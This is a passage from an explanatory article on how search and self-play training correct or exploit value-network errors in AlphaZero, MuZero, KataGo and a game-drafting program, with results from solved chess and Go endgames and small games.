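Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write the quantity that step 4 reduces as

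$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large network settings. Here v is the network's score for the position, p<sub>a</sub> is the prior of move a, and π<sub>a</sub> is the move's visit share.

The policy network is trained on visit shares from a search that relies on the value network, so it can learn the value network's errors. The value network is trained on the game result z, which is determined by the rules. The average of (z - v)² is smallest when v equals the average result, so ten games with three wins and seven losses pull v towards -0.4, whatever its previous value.

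The game result is an accurate but scarce training signal. Each game provides visit shares for every position but only one result, and the random moves in training games make that result noisy. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the value network therefore learns more slowly than the policy network. KataGo compensates by playing more games with the same computation and training the policy network on fewer positions from each.

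### The life of an overrated position

Suppose a program can choose between a quiet move worth 0 and an attack that its value network scores at +0.4. The network learned this score from 100 games between earlier versions of the program. The attacker won 70 of them because the defender missed the refutation. The program's search has since improved, and the defender now finds the refutation in nine games out of ten, so attacking now averages -0.8.

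The attack has a refutation 20 moves ahead, too deep for the search to find when the program chooses its move. The program attacks, and the first round of training slightly worsens the error by raising the attack's prior, because the attack received most of the visits. The defender uses the same network and also misjudges the position. But it runs a new search at every move, and it wins once the refutation is close enough for the search to find.

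After 100 such games, the training data contain 80 wins and 120 losses for the attacker. A network that fits these data scores the position at (80 - 120)/200 = -0.2. The next search scores the quiet move higher, so the attack gets fewer visits and its prior falls too.

Training repairs the error only if the defender finds the refutation at some point. Otherwise, the attacker keeps winning and training reinforces the error. Repair can also stop early. A score of -0.2 is still far too high, but it is low enough that the program avoids the attack and collects little new evidence about it. Errors are harder to repair in underrated positions because the search avoids them from the start. AlphaZero plays some random early moves and adds noise to its root priors partly to explore such positions.

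A scoring function gets none of this correction if designers train it once and then search hard for whatever it rates highest. In the earlier example with one good move and fifty bad ones, a program with fixed scores had a 68% chance of rating a bad move highest, and if it did, it would repeat the mistake every time it reached the position. Suppose instead that playing a bad move replaced its score with its true value of 0. On average, only 50 × 2.3%, or about 1.1, of the bad moves start with a score above the good move's 0.5, so the program would make about one mistake in total and then always play the good move. Real training needs many games to lower one score, and lowering it can disturb others, but it still produces the most evidence against the errors that attract the search.

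Tsai, Chen and colleagues followed real misjudged positions through training in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). They measured each position's regret, the squared difference between the search values and the game's final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. Their program kept a list of high-regret positions and started about half of its training games from them.

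In one of these positions, in 9×9 Go, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones without losing their own. At first the program won 47% of its games from there against an ordinary AlphaZero program, but within a few rounds of training it won more than 90%. Its win rate from another position with the same pattern rose from 47% to 85%, so it had learned more than a single sequence of moves.

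Across listed positions in 9×9 Go, average regret fell from 0.655 when a position joined the list to 0.296 when it left. The fall was smaller in 10×10 Othello (0.828 to 0.638) and 11×11 Hex (0.848 to 0.657). These averages exaggerate the repair because the program chose positions for their high regret. Some had high regret only because of one unlucky game, so their regret would have fallen on replay even without learning. The win rates from individual positions are better evidence.

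### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on 9×9 Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their first expert was a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and scored positions with random rollouts.

Two networks first learned to imitate this search from 100,000 positions, each from a different game. One learned to predict only the move the search chose, and the other learned to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, yet the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on decisions where the choice matters more.

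Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, this time from the network's own games, added 120 points. Without search, the network then played about as well as the 10,000-simulation search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

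Anthony and colleagues then compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, a standard method that plays games without search and makes the winning side's moves more likely. Both methods started from the same network. Over five training runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved steadily. They suggest that search kept the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move.

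The final program's policy network was first trained on about 550,000 positions, then a value network was added and training continued for another 7.4 million. Late in training, the networks playing without search were stronger than the full search had been earlier. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, when each side ran 10,000 simulations, and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 2.0, which was unavailable for testing, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

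The Hex experiments showed that a network can learn from a search's results and that the next search can build on what the network learned. The experiments measured playing strength, so they don't show how much of the gain came from lowering inflated scores.

### Where MuZero's search helps

A search can help by choosing better moves in matches, choosing better moves in training games, or giving the policy network better targets. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these roles in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training versions of MuZero that used the full search for only some roles. They used three simulated robots, three video games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go.

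A version without the full search chose moves directly from its policy network and learned from targets that looked only one step ahead. The table gives the scores of three versions that played without search after training, on a scale where an untrained program scores 0 and the complete MuZero, which also searches in the final test, scores 100.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for training moves | Search for both |
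|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (robot) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheetah (robot) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Humanoid (robot) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A version that never used the full search had a median score of 47. Using search throughout training raised the median to 90, and searching in the final test added only another ten points.

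Shallow search was often enough for training. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search was better in both. In Minipacman, a simplified maze game, deeper search made the program worse. Below the first move in the search tree, balancing high scores against exploration mattered only in Go.

For most of these tasks, then, search corrects errors mainly during training, and the network has already learned the corrections by the time it is tested. The test-time gain is therefore a poor measure of how many errors search corrects overall, because the network playing without search was also trained on search results.

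Go is different because search still helps a trained network substantially. The trained network won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program at the level of a strong amateur. Search raised this to 72%, a gain of about 235 Elo points, by correcting errors during play. In AlphaGo Zero, search added 2,130 points, also on top of a network that had learned from millions of searched games. Go has too many positions for a network to store every correction, and unlike most of the other tasks, it has an opponent who punishes the errors that remain.

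Search in the final test was less useful when Hamrick and colleagues increased the number of simulations per move. On every task except Go, they took programs that had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move and tested them with up to 625. At 625, the median score was about five points lower than at the original setting. Errors in MuZero's learned model may be partly responsible, but replacing the model with the exact simulator raised the median to only about two points above the original score.

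They also trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for programs that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new kind of maze. At 3,125 simulations, scores fell even with the exact simulator. Search could not make up for value and policy networks that were inaccurate in unfamiliar mazes.

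Hamrick and colleagues saw the most severe failure when they replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, where each position has five moves, playing the highest-scoring one was much worse than playing the policy network's choice.

Hamrick and colleagues explain that the value network makes larger errors after moves the policy network rarely plays, because training seldom includes the resulting positions. Breadth-first search examines those moves as readily as any others. This looks like error exploitation under exact rules, although they did not rerun the search with accurate scores to confirm it. Their breadth-first search also passed the highest score up the tree instead of an average and chose moves by score instead of visit count, so it removed the protections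 in the second and third premises along with the prior. A value network trained by self-play can therefore be accurate enough for the search it trained with but too inaccurate for a search that examines other positions.

### Positions that self-play does not reach

Training can repair a position's score only if the program's games reach that position or others like it. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and chooses moves at random only near the start, so it reaches few unusual positions late in the game. In Trudeau and Bowling's Connect Four experiments, the number of different unfinished positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth grew quickly at first. Growth slowed abruptly at the tenth move, where the random choices stopped, and the number fell steadily after the eighteenth because many games had already ended.

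Their alternative, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from an archive of earlier positions. One version of the archive holds positions from the program's games, and another holds all the unfinished positions that appeared in its searches. Many of the searched positions never occurred on the board, but they matter because the search relies on their scores too. Trudeau (2023), in a master's thesis also called *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, compares the problem to that of an explorer who finds a promising place and then can't get back to it. An archive guarantees that training can return to an interesting late position, which normal training games do not.

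Trudeau and Bowling trained AlphaZero and four versions of Go-Exploit 30 times each in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The table shows the range across the four versions. Each error is the average squared difference between the value network's score and the result of the game.

| Measure | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero, early in training | 48–58% | 75–80% |
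| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero, end of training | 59–64% | 64–67% |
| Error on positions in games: AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Error on positions in games: Go-Exploit | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |
| Error on positions in searches: AlphaZero | 0.161 | 0.244 |
| Error on positions in searches: Go-Exploit | 0.108–0.136 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit's value network was more accurate than AlphaZero's even in games that began from the normal opening position, the only kind AlphaZero trains on. The comparison is imperfect because each program's errors were measured on its own games, and some programs' games may be easier to predict.

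Wider coverage is only one possible cause of Go-Exploit's gains. Games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step, which gave it more independent results to learn from. Most versions also worked best with fewer random moves, which made the results less noisy. Trudeau and Bowling consider all three likely causes but did not measure their effects separately.

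When Tsai and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer training, Go-Exploit's early lead over AlphaZero disappeared. Go-Exploit finished about 20 Elo points behind in 9×9 Go, 20 ahead in Othello and 38 behind in Hex. They suggest that choosing archive positions at random works early on, when the network's evaluations of many of them are wrong, but wastes most games later, when nearly all are correct.

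Their own program, which restarts from misjudged positions, finished 70 to 84 points ahead of AlphaZero in the three games. The difference was clearest when they continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that had almost stopped improving. Before the extra training, it won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size. Continuing with AlphaZero's method brought this to 70.2%, Go-Exploit left it at 69.2%, and restarting from misjudged positions raised it to 78.2%. Ordinary self-play had therefore left errors that the network could unlearn with enough training on the positions it misjudged.

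In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's developer describes a more extreme example, training the program on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this the hardest Go problem ever composed. It contains strange shapes and fights between huge groups in which a single early choice can matter 100 moves later. Before this training, KataGo was already among the strongest Go programs, but it missed many of the key moves, as did every other program known to have tried.

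The developer then ran self-play for a week, with about 70% of the games starting from the problem or variations on it. KataGo received the positions without any human judgement of who was ahead or what to play. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves people had found, including one that emerged only in the last few days of the run, and proposed three new ones. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, while KataGo's line had White winning by one or two. KataGo still misjudged some variations badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move.

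Training on unusual positions may have a drawback. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release of networks for which 5–10% of training games started from human and other outside positions, warns that some may be slightly weaker than their predecessors in head-to-head games. A possible reason is that they use part of their capacity on shapes that seldom arise in ordinary self-play, though a different opponent might create them.

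Adding positions by hand also requires knowing which ones the network misjudges. After attackers beat KataGo with groups of stones that form a loop, its developers added many such groups to the training data. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of them correctly, but that loops, eyes and capturing races can combine in too many ways for added examples to cover them all.

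## How search fares against known perfect play

Most of the evidence so far comes from win rates, which combine many decisions into one number. In a solved position, researchers know the true result of every legal move, so they can judge each decision separately. They can count how often search corrects the raw network's mistakes and how often it introduces a mistake where the network had chosen a good move.

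### Chess endgames with up to five pieces

Chess tablebases store the computed results of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. The test covered three endgames with three pieces and six with four, leaving out positions where every move leads to the same result. It also covered 830,716 positions from a 1% sample of a harder five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen).

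The program chose one move in each position. Haque counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win was still correct. The table shows how often a fully trained network made mistakes.

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw network) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
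| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Across 20.6 million four-piece positions, 1,600 simulations cut the fully trained network's mistakes from 47,581 to 89. Training mattered even more than search. An early network, saved after 60 updates from random play, made about 2.06 million mistakes without search and about 80,000 with 1,600 simulations, still more than the fully trained network made without search.

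Haque also grouped the positions by decision depth. For a win, this is the number of moves to checkmate, counting both players' moves. For a draw, it is the length of the longest checkmate that a wrong move would allow. The raw network made mistakes most often at decision depths with few positions, even when checkmate was close. Its training may have included few such positions, though Haque did not examine the training games. Search errors did not follow this pattern and occurred mostly at large depths. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reported that a small search removed every error at depths below 35. This can't be true of all the endgames, because Haque's thesis describes search errors at depths of 23 and 33.

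Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a later version of the program on more endgames. Without search, it chose wrongly in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. In the endgames where they added a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes. Stockfish's alpha-beta search does not average evaluations, so search can greatly reduce mistakes without averaging.

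### When search overrules a correct policy

In most positions where the search chose wrongly, the raw network had also chosen wrongly. But Haque lists 46 positions where the raw network was right and the searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. Nineteen were four-piece positions and 27 came from the five-piece sample.

In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn to d4 but only draws by moving the king to b3. The policy network gave the winning move a slightly higher prior than the drawing move, 0.356 against 0.348, but the value network scored the drawing move slightly higher, at +0.146 against +0.105. The true values are 0 for the drawing move and +1 for the winning move.

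The winning line runs as follows:

1. White plays the pawn to d4 and Black plays g5. Both pawns then race forward, and each becomes a queen, White's on d8 and Black's on g1.
2. White's queen gives check on d3, and Black's king goes to c1.
3. White's queen gives check on c3, and the king goes to d1.
4. White's queen gives check on a1. The king has to leave the bottom row, and White captures the queen on g1.

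The value network scored positions early in this race close to 0, as if they were draws. Its score rose above +0.99 only after the last check, 15 moves into the line. At about 2,200 simulations, the search began to reach these late positions and the winning move's Q jumped. From about 2,700 simulations onward, the program chose the winning move.

The larger error here was in the winning move's score, which was about 0.9 too low, while the drawing move's score was only about 0.15 too high. An inflated score mattered more in another position, where White had a king and pawn against a king and rook. The value network gave +0.91 to a move that only draws and +0.85 to one that wins, and the search kept choosing the drawing move until about 12,000 simulations. This looks like error exploitation, because an accurate score of 0 for the draw would have put the winning move far ahead. But the policy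 network had also preferred the draw, so the search failed to correct the mistake but didn't introduce it.

The longest reversal Haque describes came in the five-piece endgame. The program chose a winning rook move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to king moves that only draw. It returned to a winning move only after 80,187 simulations, about 50 times the largest budget in the main test. Because the prior loses influence as visits accumulate, a long search can override a correct policy if the value network consistently misevaluates the positions that follow.

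### Policy and value predictions that contradict each other

Grupen and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how far AlphaZero's policy and value predictions disagree. They compared the search's move probabilities with a second set, obtained by looking one move ahead and favouring the moves with the best value scores. They measured the difference using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match. The two predictions contradicted each other in many positions.

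The policy and value predictions can disagree in this way because the policy is trained on visit shares and the value on game results, and nothing in the training directly requires them to agree.

Grupen and colleagues also compared the value predictions with exact results in Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. The predictions were inconsistent from one position to another and generalised poorly, even when the program's policy was optimal. Search had hidden these faults, so the program's good play did not show that its values were accurate.

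The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes the training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses moves by its value scores instead of its policy, and it adds rotated or reflected copies of positions whose value scores disagree most. These changes reduced the disagreement between policy and value by up to 76%, the average value error by up to 55%, and a separate measure of how poorly the values generalised by up to 50%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the program trained, although substantial value errors remained.

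### Go endgames with a half-point margin

A Go board fills up during the game, so researchers can't build tablebases as they do for chess. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, instead used 22 endgame problems from a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Most of each board is settled, and the rest is small, separate fights. White, who moves first, wins by half a point with perfect play, and most of the problems have only one or two winning moves.

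An exact solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on the original problems and on modified versions with clearer boundaries between the fights. They added 126 positions from games of perfect play and 371 from simplified versions of one large problem, C.11. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

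| Test set | Positions | Raw network | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Search reduced total mistakes from about 26 to 14. The gain was much smaller than in four-piece chess, where 400 simulations removed more than 98% of the mistakes.

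Husna and Müller then increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits. A weaker network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Chance may explain some of the decline, because one problem in a set of 22 changes the score by 4.5 percentage points and the results varied between runs.

Individual positions show a similar reversal. In the modified version of C.11, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits, but with more search it switched to a losing one. Its estimated chances of winning were high for both moves, so the estimates did not reliably distinguish the winning move from the losing one.

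KataGo never solved another problem, C.3. The only winning move had a prior of about 10%, while three losing moves had priors of 35%, 17% and 11%. Even with more than 200,000 visits, the search only switched between the losing moves. Haque and colleagues report that KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at about 30–34%, although White has a certain win.

A whole-board search has to consider the order in which players switch between fights. Three fights of four moves each can be interleaved in 34,650 ways, even if the order inside each fight is fixed. The solver avoids this by analysing each fight separately. KataGo's network must also distinguish small differences in the value of moves in different fights, and Husna and Müller found that it often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. If the network makes this error throughout the tree, averaging can't remove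 it.

One such mistake can lose a game with a half-point margin. KataGo played the winning side against the exact solver from 120 positions in the perfect games and won 109 times, or 90.8%.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero programs on two small games, Connect Four and Chomp, and compared each move with an exact solver's choice. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

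Perfect play in Chomp depends on a quantity called the Grundy number. The position with only the top-left square left has a Grundy number of 0. For any other position s, the number is

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\}$$

where mex means the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from the set. If g(s) is 0, every move leads to a position with a different number, and the player to move is losing. Otherwise, at least one move leads to a position with a Grundy number of 0, and that move wins.

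On a 2×2 board, for example, the first player can take the bottom-right square and leave an L of three squares. Either reply leaves one square beside the losing one, a position with a Grundy number of 1. The L therefore has a Grundy number of 0, so the first player wins.

The same idea works on any square board. The first player leaves one row and one column of equal length, then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. In logged games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program followed this strategy without a mistake.

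On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, that first move leaves arms of different lengths, so copying fails. The program did not learn to recognise positions with a Grundy number of 0, the feature that determines perfect play. The table shows how often its moves matched the solver's with 800 simulations per move. The Chomp figures count only positions where a winning move existed.

| Game | Full games | Random positions | Full games after training with solver moves |
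|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 100% |

All 180 games in the first column contained mistakes, and the program always got the first move wrong on both Chomp boards. The Connect Four test was stricter than Haque's because a winning move counted as correct only if it led to the fastest win. But the program also made mistakes there that were worse than choosing a slower win. In one logged game, it opened away from the centre and turned a winning position into a losing one.

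Zhou and Riis (2022) explain in *Impartial Games* why a network might struggle with Chomp by studying the related game of Nim. Players take any number of counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are a loss for that player, but adding one counter to any heap makes the position a win. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue to the result, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

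Zhou and Riis found that on larger Nim boards the value network did no better than guessing. Averaging its scores does not help, so the search has to get close to the end of the game to find useful evidence. The pattern was similar in Chomp. In one logged game on the 10×11 board, the program got its first three moves wrong, then played a winning move whenever one existed once the board had shrunk.

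Kong and colleagues also found misleading results in the test games, which each program played against itself. In Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position won 14.4% of the time because the opponent later made a mistake. In Chomp, this happened 3.1% of the time on the 9×10 board and 4.3% on the 10×11 board. If the same happens in training games, the value network learns to rate some lost positions as wins.

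Adding the solver's moves to the training targets produced the improvement in the table's last column. The network could therefore learn to play much better than it did after ordinary training. Even the program that played perfectly from the start of 10×11 Chomp was right in only 29 of 35 random positions.

The training runs were small, with 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board. Kong and colleagues did not vary the number of simulations or test the raw network separately, so their results show which mistakes remained after search but not how many search corrected.

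### What search corrected, missed and spoiled

Haque's results allow a partial count of each outcome. The Go study gives only the net change.

| Test | Raw network's mistakes | Corrected | Still wrong | Right before search, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-piece chess, 1,600 simulations | 47,581 | at least 47,511 | at most 70 | at least 19 |
| Five-piece chess, 1,600 simulations | about 15,400 | at least 15,200 | at most 204 | at least 27 |
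| Go endgames, 100 visits | about 26 | about 12 net | about 14 in total | not counted |

In four-piece chess endgames, search corrected between about 500 and 2,500 of the raw network's mistakes for each correct choice it spoiled. In the five-piece sample, the ratio was between about 70 and 560. At least a fifth of the four-piece mistakes remaining after 1,600 simulations were ones the raw network would not have made. These figures are bounds because Haque lists a spoiled choice only if search chose wrongly at all three lengths tested.

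Solved positions are a narrow sample of the positions these programs face. The chess endgames have at most five pieces, so the search can often reach exact results, and having the true rules helps most when it can. The Go problems divide into separate fights, but few middle-game positions do. Nobody knows the true values of most chess and Go positions before the endgame, and the error rates there could be very different.

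The chess test also gave every legal arrangement of the pieces equal weight, however rarely it occurs in a game. The 0.0004% error rate in that test is therefore not an upper limit on how often an opponent could steer the program into positions it gets wrong.

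## What happens when the rules or the final score are learned

In the solved chess endgames, the search had exact rules and could often reach exact results. Many problems provide neither, so a program may have to learn the rules from experience or estimate who has won even after the last move. The table shows how far three other kinds of program can rely on exact rules and final results, as AlphaZero does.

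| Program | Next position in the search | Final score in the search | What the evaluator learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | exact | exact | results of its own games |
| MuZero, in board games | learned | learned | results of its own games |
| Hero-drafting program | exact | learned | results of games between people |
| Language-model search | exact | learned | solutions to other problems |

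### How MuZero searches without rules

MuZero replaces the rules inside its search with three learned functions. The representation function turns the current board or video-game screen into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a prediction of any immediate reward, such as points scored. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns the priors and the value score. A simulation therefore starts from the real position and passes only from one hidden state to the next.

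The model only has to learn what it needs for its predictions, so a hidden state doesn't have to describe a legal position. The training procedure takes a position from a stored game, applies the dynamics function to the next five moves from that game, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. In board games, the comparison is with the search's visit shares and the final result.

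Below the root, MuZero's search replaces all three of AlphaZero's uses of the exact rules with learned networks. The dynamics function supplies the positions. The program removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network to give them very low priors, which the network learns to do because illegal moves never occur in the training games. A simulation can also continue past the end of a game, where the value network must keep predicting the final result. A checkmate in the tree therefore counts as a loss only if the value network evaluates it as one.

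In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found no measurable loss of strength from learning the rules. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, and it still matched AlphaZero when both programs had up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Longer searches helped much less in 57 Atari video games. The gains levelled off at about 100 simulations and scores fell slightly after that, which the researchers attribute to a less accurate model.

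The Go result shows that a program can play strongly without exact rules inside its search tree. But MuZero still plays its training games under the real rules, so the results of those games can correct the mistakes its model causes.

### Where the learned model fails

A model that learns from a program's own games may be accurate only for the kind of play those games contain. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on three tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 MuZero programs on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. To measure a model's error on a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards the sequence really earned with the rewards the model predicted:

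$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k\;\right|$$

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the real reward at step k, r̂<sub>k</sub> is the predicted one, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The error for the program's own way of playing was close to zero over a few steps and grew steadily over longer sequences. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other tasks, by how likely the program was to play it. The error was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern became clearer as training went on.

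They also tested whether a model could accurately evaluate how its own program played later in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about this later behaviour. This limits what search can discover, because search has no basis for choosing a better way of playing if the model evaluates it wrongly.

He and colleagues tested how these errors affect search by running tree searches with the learned model and with the true one. Each search used either the program's own priors or equal priors for all actions. They scored leaves by random play inside the model instead of with the value network, so that the results would depend mainly on the model.

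With equal priors, search through the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but far less than search through the true model. With the program's own priors and enough simulations, search through the learned model beat the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search through the true model did. It never beat the raw policy in Breakout.

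The policy prior therefore also steers the search away from the moves whose consequences the model predicts worst, because those are the moves that training seldom favoured and that the prior already penalises. In Cart Pole, He et al. confirmed that simulations guided by the program's priors followed sequences with smaller prediction errors than simulations guided by equal priors.

These tests leave out MuZero's value network, so they exaggerate the harm to MuZero in normal play. With all its parts in place, MuZero's search did substantially better than its raw policy throughout training. Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained MuZero programs an exact simulator, and the programs improved very little. Exact rules inside the tree matter most when a search tries moves that training did not cover, and a good prior keeps most searches away from such moves.

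### A draft whose result nobody knows

The opposite case has exact rules but no exact final score. In the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, two teams of five draft their characters, called heroes, before a match. They take turns banning six heroes and picking ten from a pool of 90. The rules of this draft are exact, but a finished draft has no winner until ten people have played the match.

Segan and colleagues built an AlphaZero-style program for the draft and had to learn the final score, so they trained a win-probability model on 1.94 million real drafts and their results. It predicts the winner of a new match about 57% of the time, which is a useful edge in a game that matches players of similar skill. The search uses PUCT to make its own choices and a network that imitates human players to make the opponent's choices. Each simulation completes the draft with imitated human picks and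 scores the two finished teams with the win-probability model.

No simulation reaches a true result, so the convergence argument fails. A longer search gets closer to the draft the model rates highest, whether or not that draft is good. Training can't correct the model either, because nobody plays the matches that the program drafts. The policy network learns from searches that all use the same fixed model.

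About 7.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> pairs of final teams are possible, and the real drafts cover a tiny part of them. To measure how far the search's teams depart from the data, Segan and colleagues counted how often each trio of heroes in a team appeared among the 3.73 million human teams in the training data. They called a team rare if any of its trios appeared fewer than 25 times. By this measure, 63% of the search's teams were rare, compared with 5% of human teams.

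The search mostly produced teams just outside the data. Of 17,200 teams, only one contained a trio that nobody had ever fielded. The search also reused a few combinations heavily. One trio (Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro), which people had fielded 13 times, appeared in 22% of all its teams. Rare teams were even more common, at 81%, with a drafter that just picked the available hero with the highest win rate, so a drafter can produce teams outside the data without a search.

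### Rare teams and overrated teams

Searching outside the training data is harmful only if the model overrates what lies there. Segan and colleagues checked this on 260,539 later matches that the model had not been trained on. They predicted each match's outcome from the strength of the individual heroes, the map and the players' skill level. The difference between this prediction and the full model's is the value the model assigns to how well the heroes work together.

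Let b be the simpler prediction, p the full model's prediction, and I the difference between their log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). The researchers fitted

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{win})}{\Pr(\text{loss})} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \alpha + \beta I$$

where α allows for an overall shift and β is the share of the claimed teamwork value that shows up in real results. A β of 1 means that the claims are the right size. Rare teams had a β of 0.92 and common teams 0.87. If the model credits a team with four extra percentage points for teamwork, about 3.7 of them are real for a rare team and 3.5 for a common one.

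Six other measures of rarity gave similar results, as did models trained only on data from before a cutoff date and tested on later matches. In contrast, the model overrated rare teams by about one point in a mode where players choose heroes without a draft.

The model's clearest error was an optimizer's curse. The 10% of human teams with the highest estimated teamwork value won about 1.45 percentage points less often than the model predicted. The shortfall was almost the same for rare and common teams, although it is much less certain for rare ones, so forbidding rare teams would not remove this error.

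People had chosen all these teams. A team that the search picks for its high score might be worse than an equally rare team that players picked for their own reasons. Real match results couldn't test this, because the search's teams had not played any matches.

### Simulated worlds with known answers

To get true values for the search's teams, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game. They began with an explicit formula for the strength of a team T:

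$$s(T)=\sum_{h}\left(w_h+V_{mh}+U_{th}\right)+\sum_{\{h,h'\}}S_{hh'}+\sum_{\{h,h',h''\}}E_{hh'h''}$$

Here w is the strength of each hero, V and U adjust it for the map m and the skill level t, S is the effect of each pair of teammates, and E is the effect of each trio. The log-odds that one team beats another equal the difference between the teams' strengths, plus an adjustment for how well each hero counters each opposing hero.

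The researchers fitted this formula to the real matches. Because the data don't determine every term exactly, the researchers drew many sets of values that were plausible given the data, and added small effects for particular combinations. Each set is one world, in which every possible team has a fixed true strength. The effect of Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro, for example, differs from world to world because 13 appearances are too few to determine it precisely.

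The worlds matched the real data on the main measurements. β was 0.89 to 0.90 for rare teams, close to the real 0.92, and the model overrated its favourite common teams by 1.41 points, against 1.44 in reality. One difference was that teams whose rarest trio had appeared only one to four times did worse in reality than in the default worlds.

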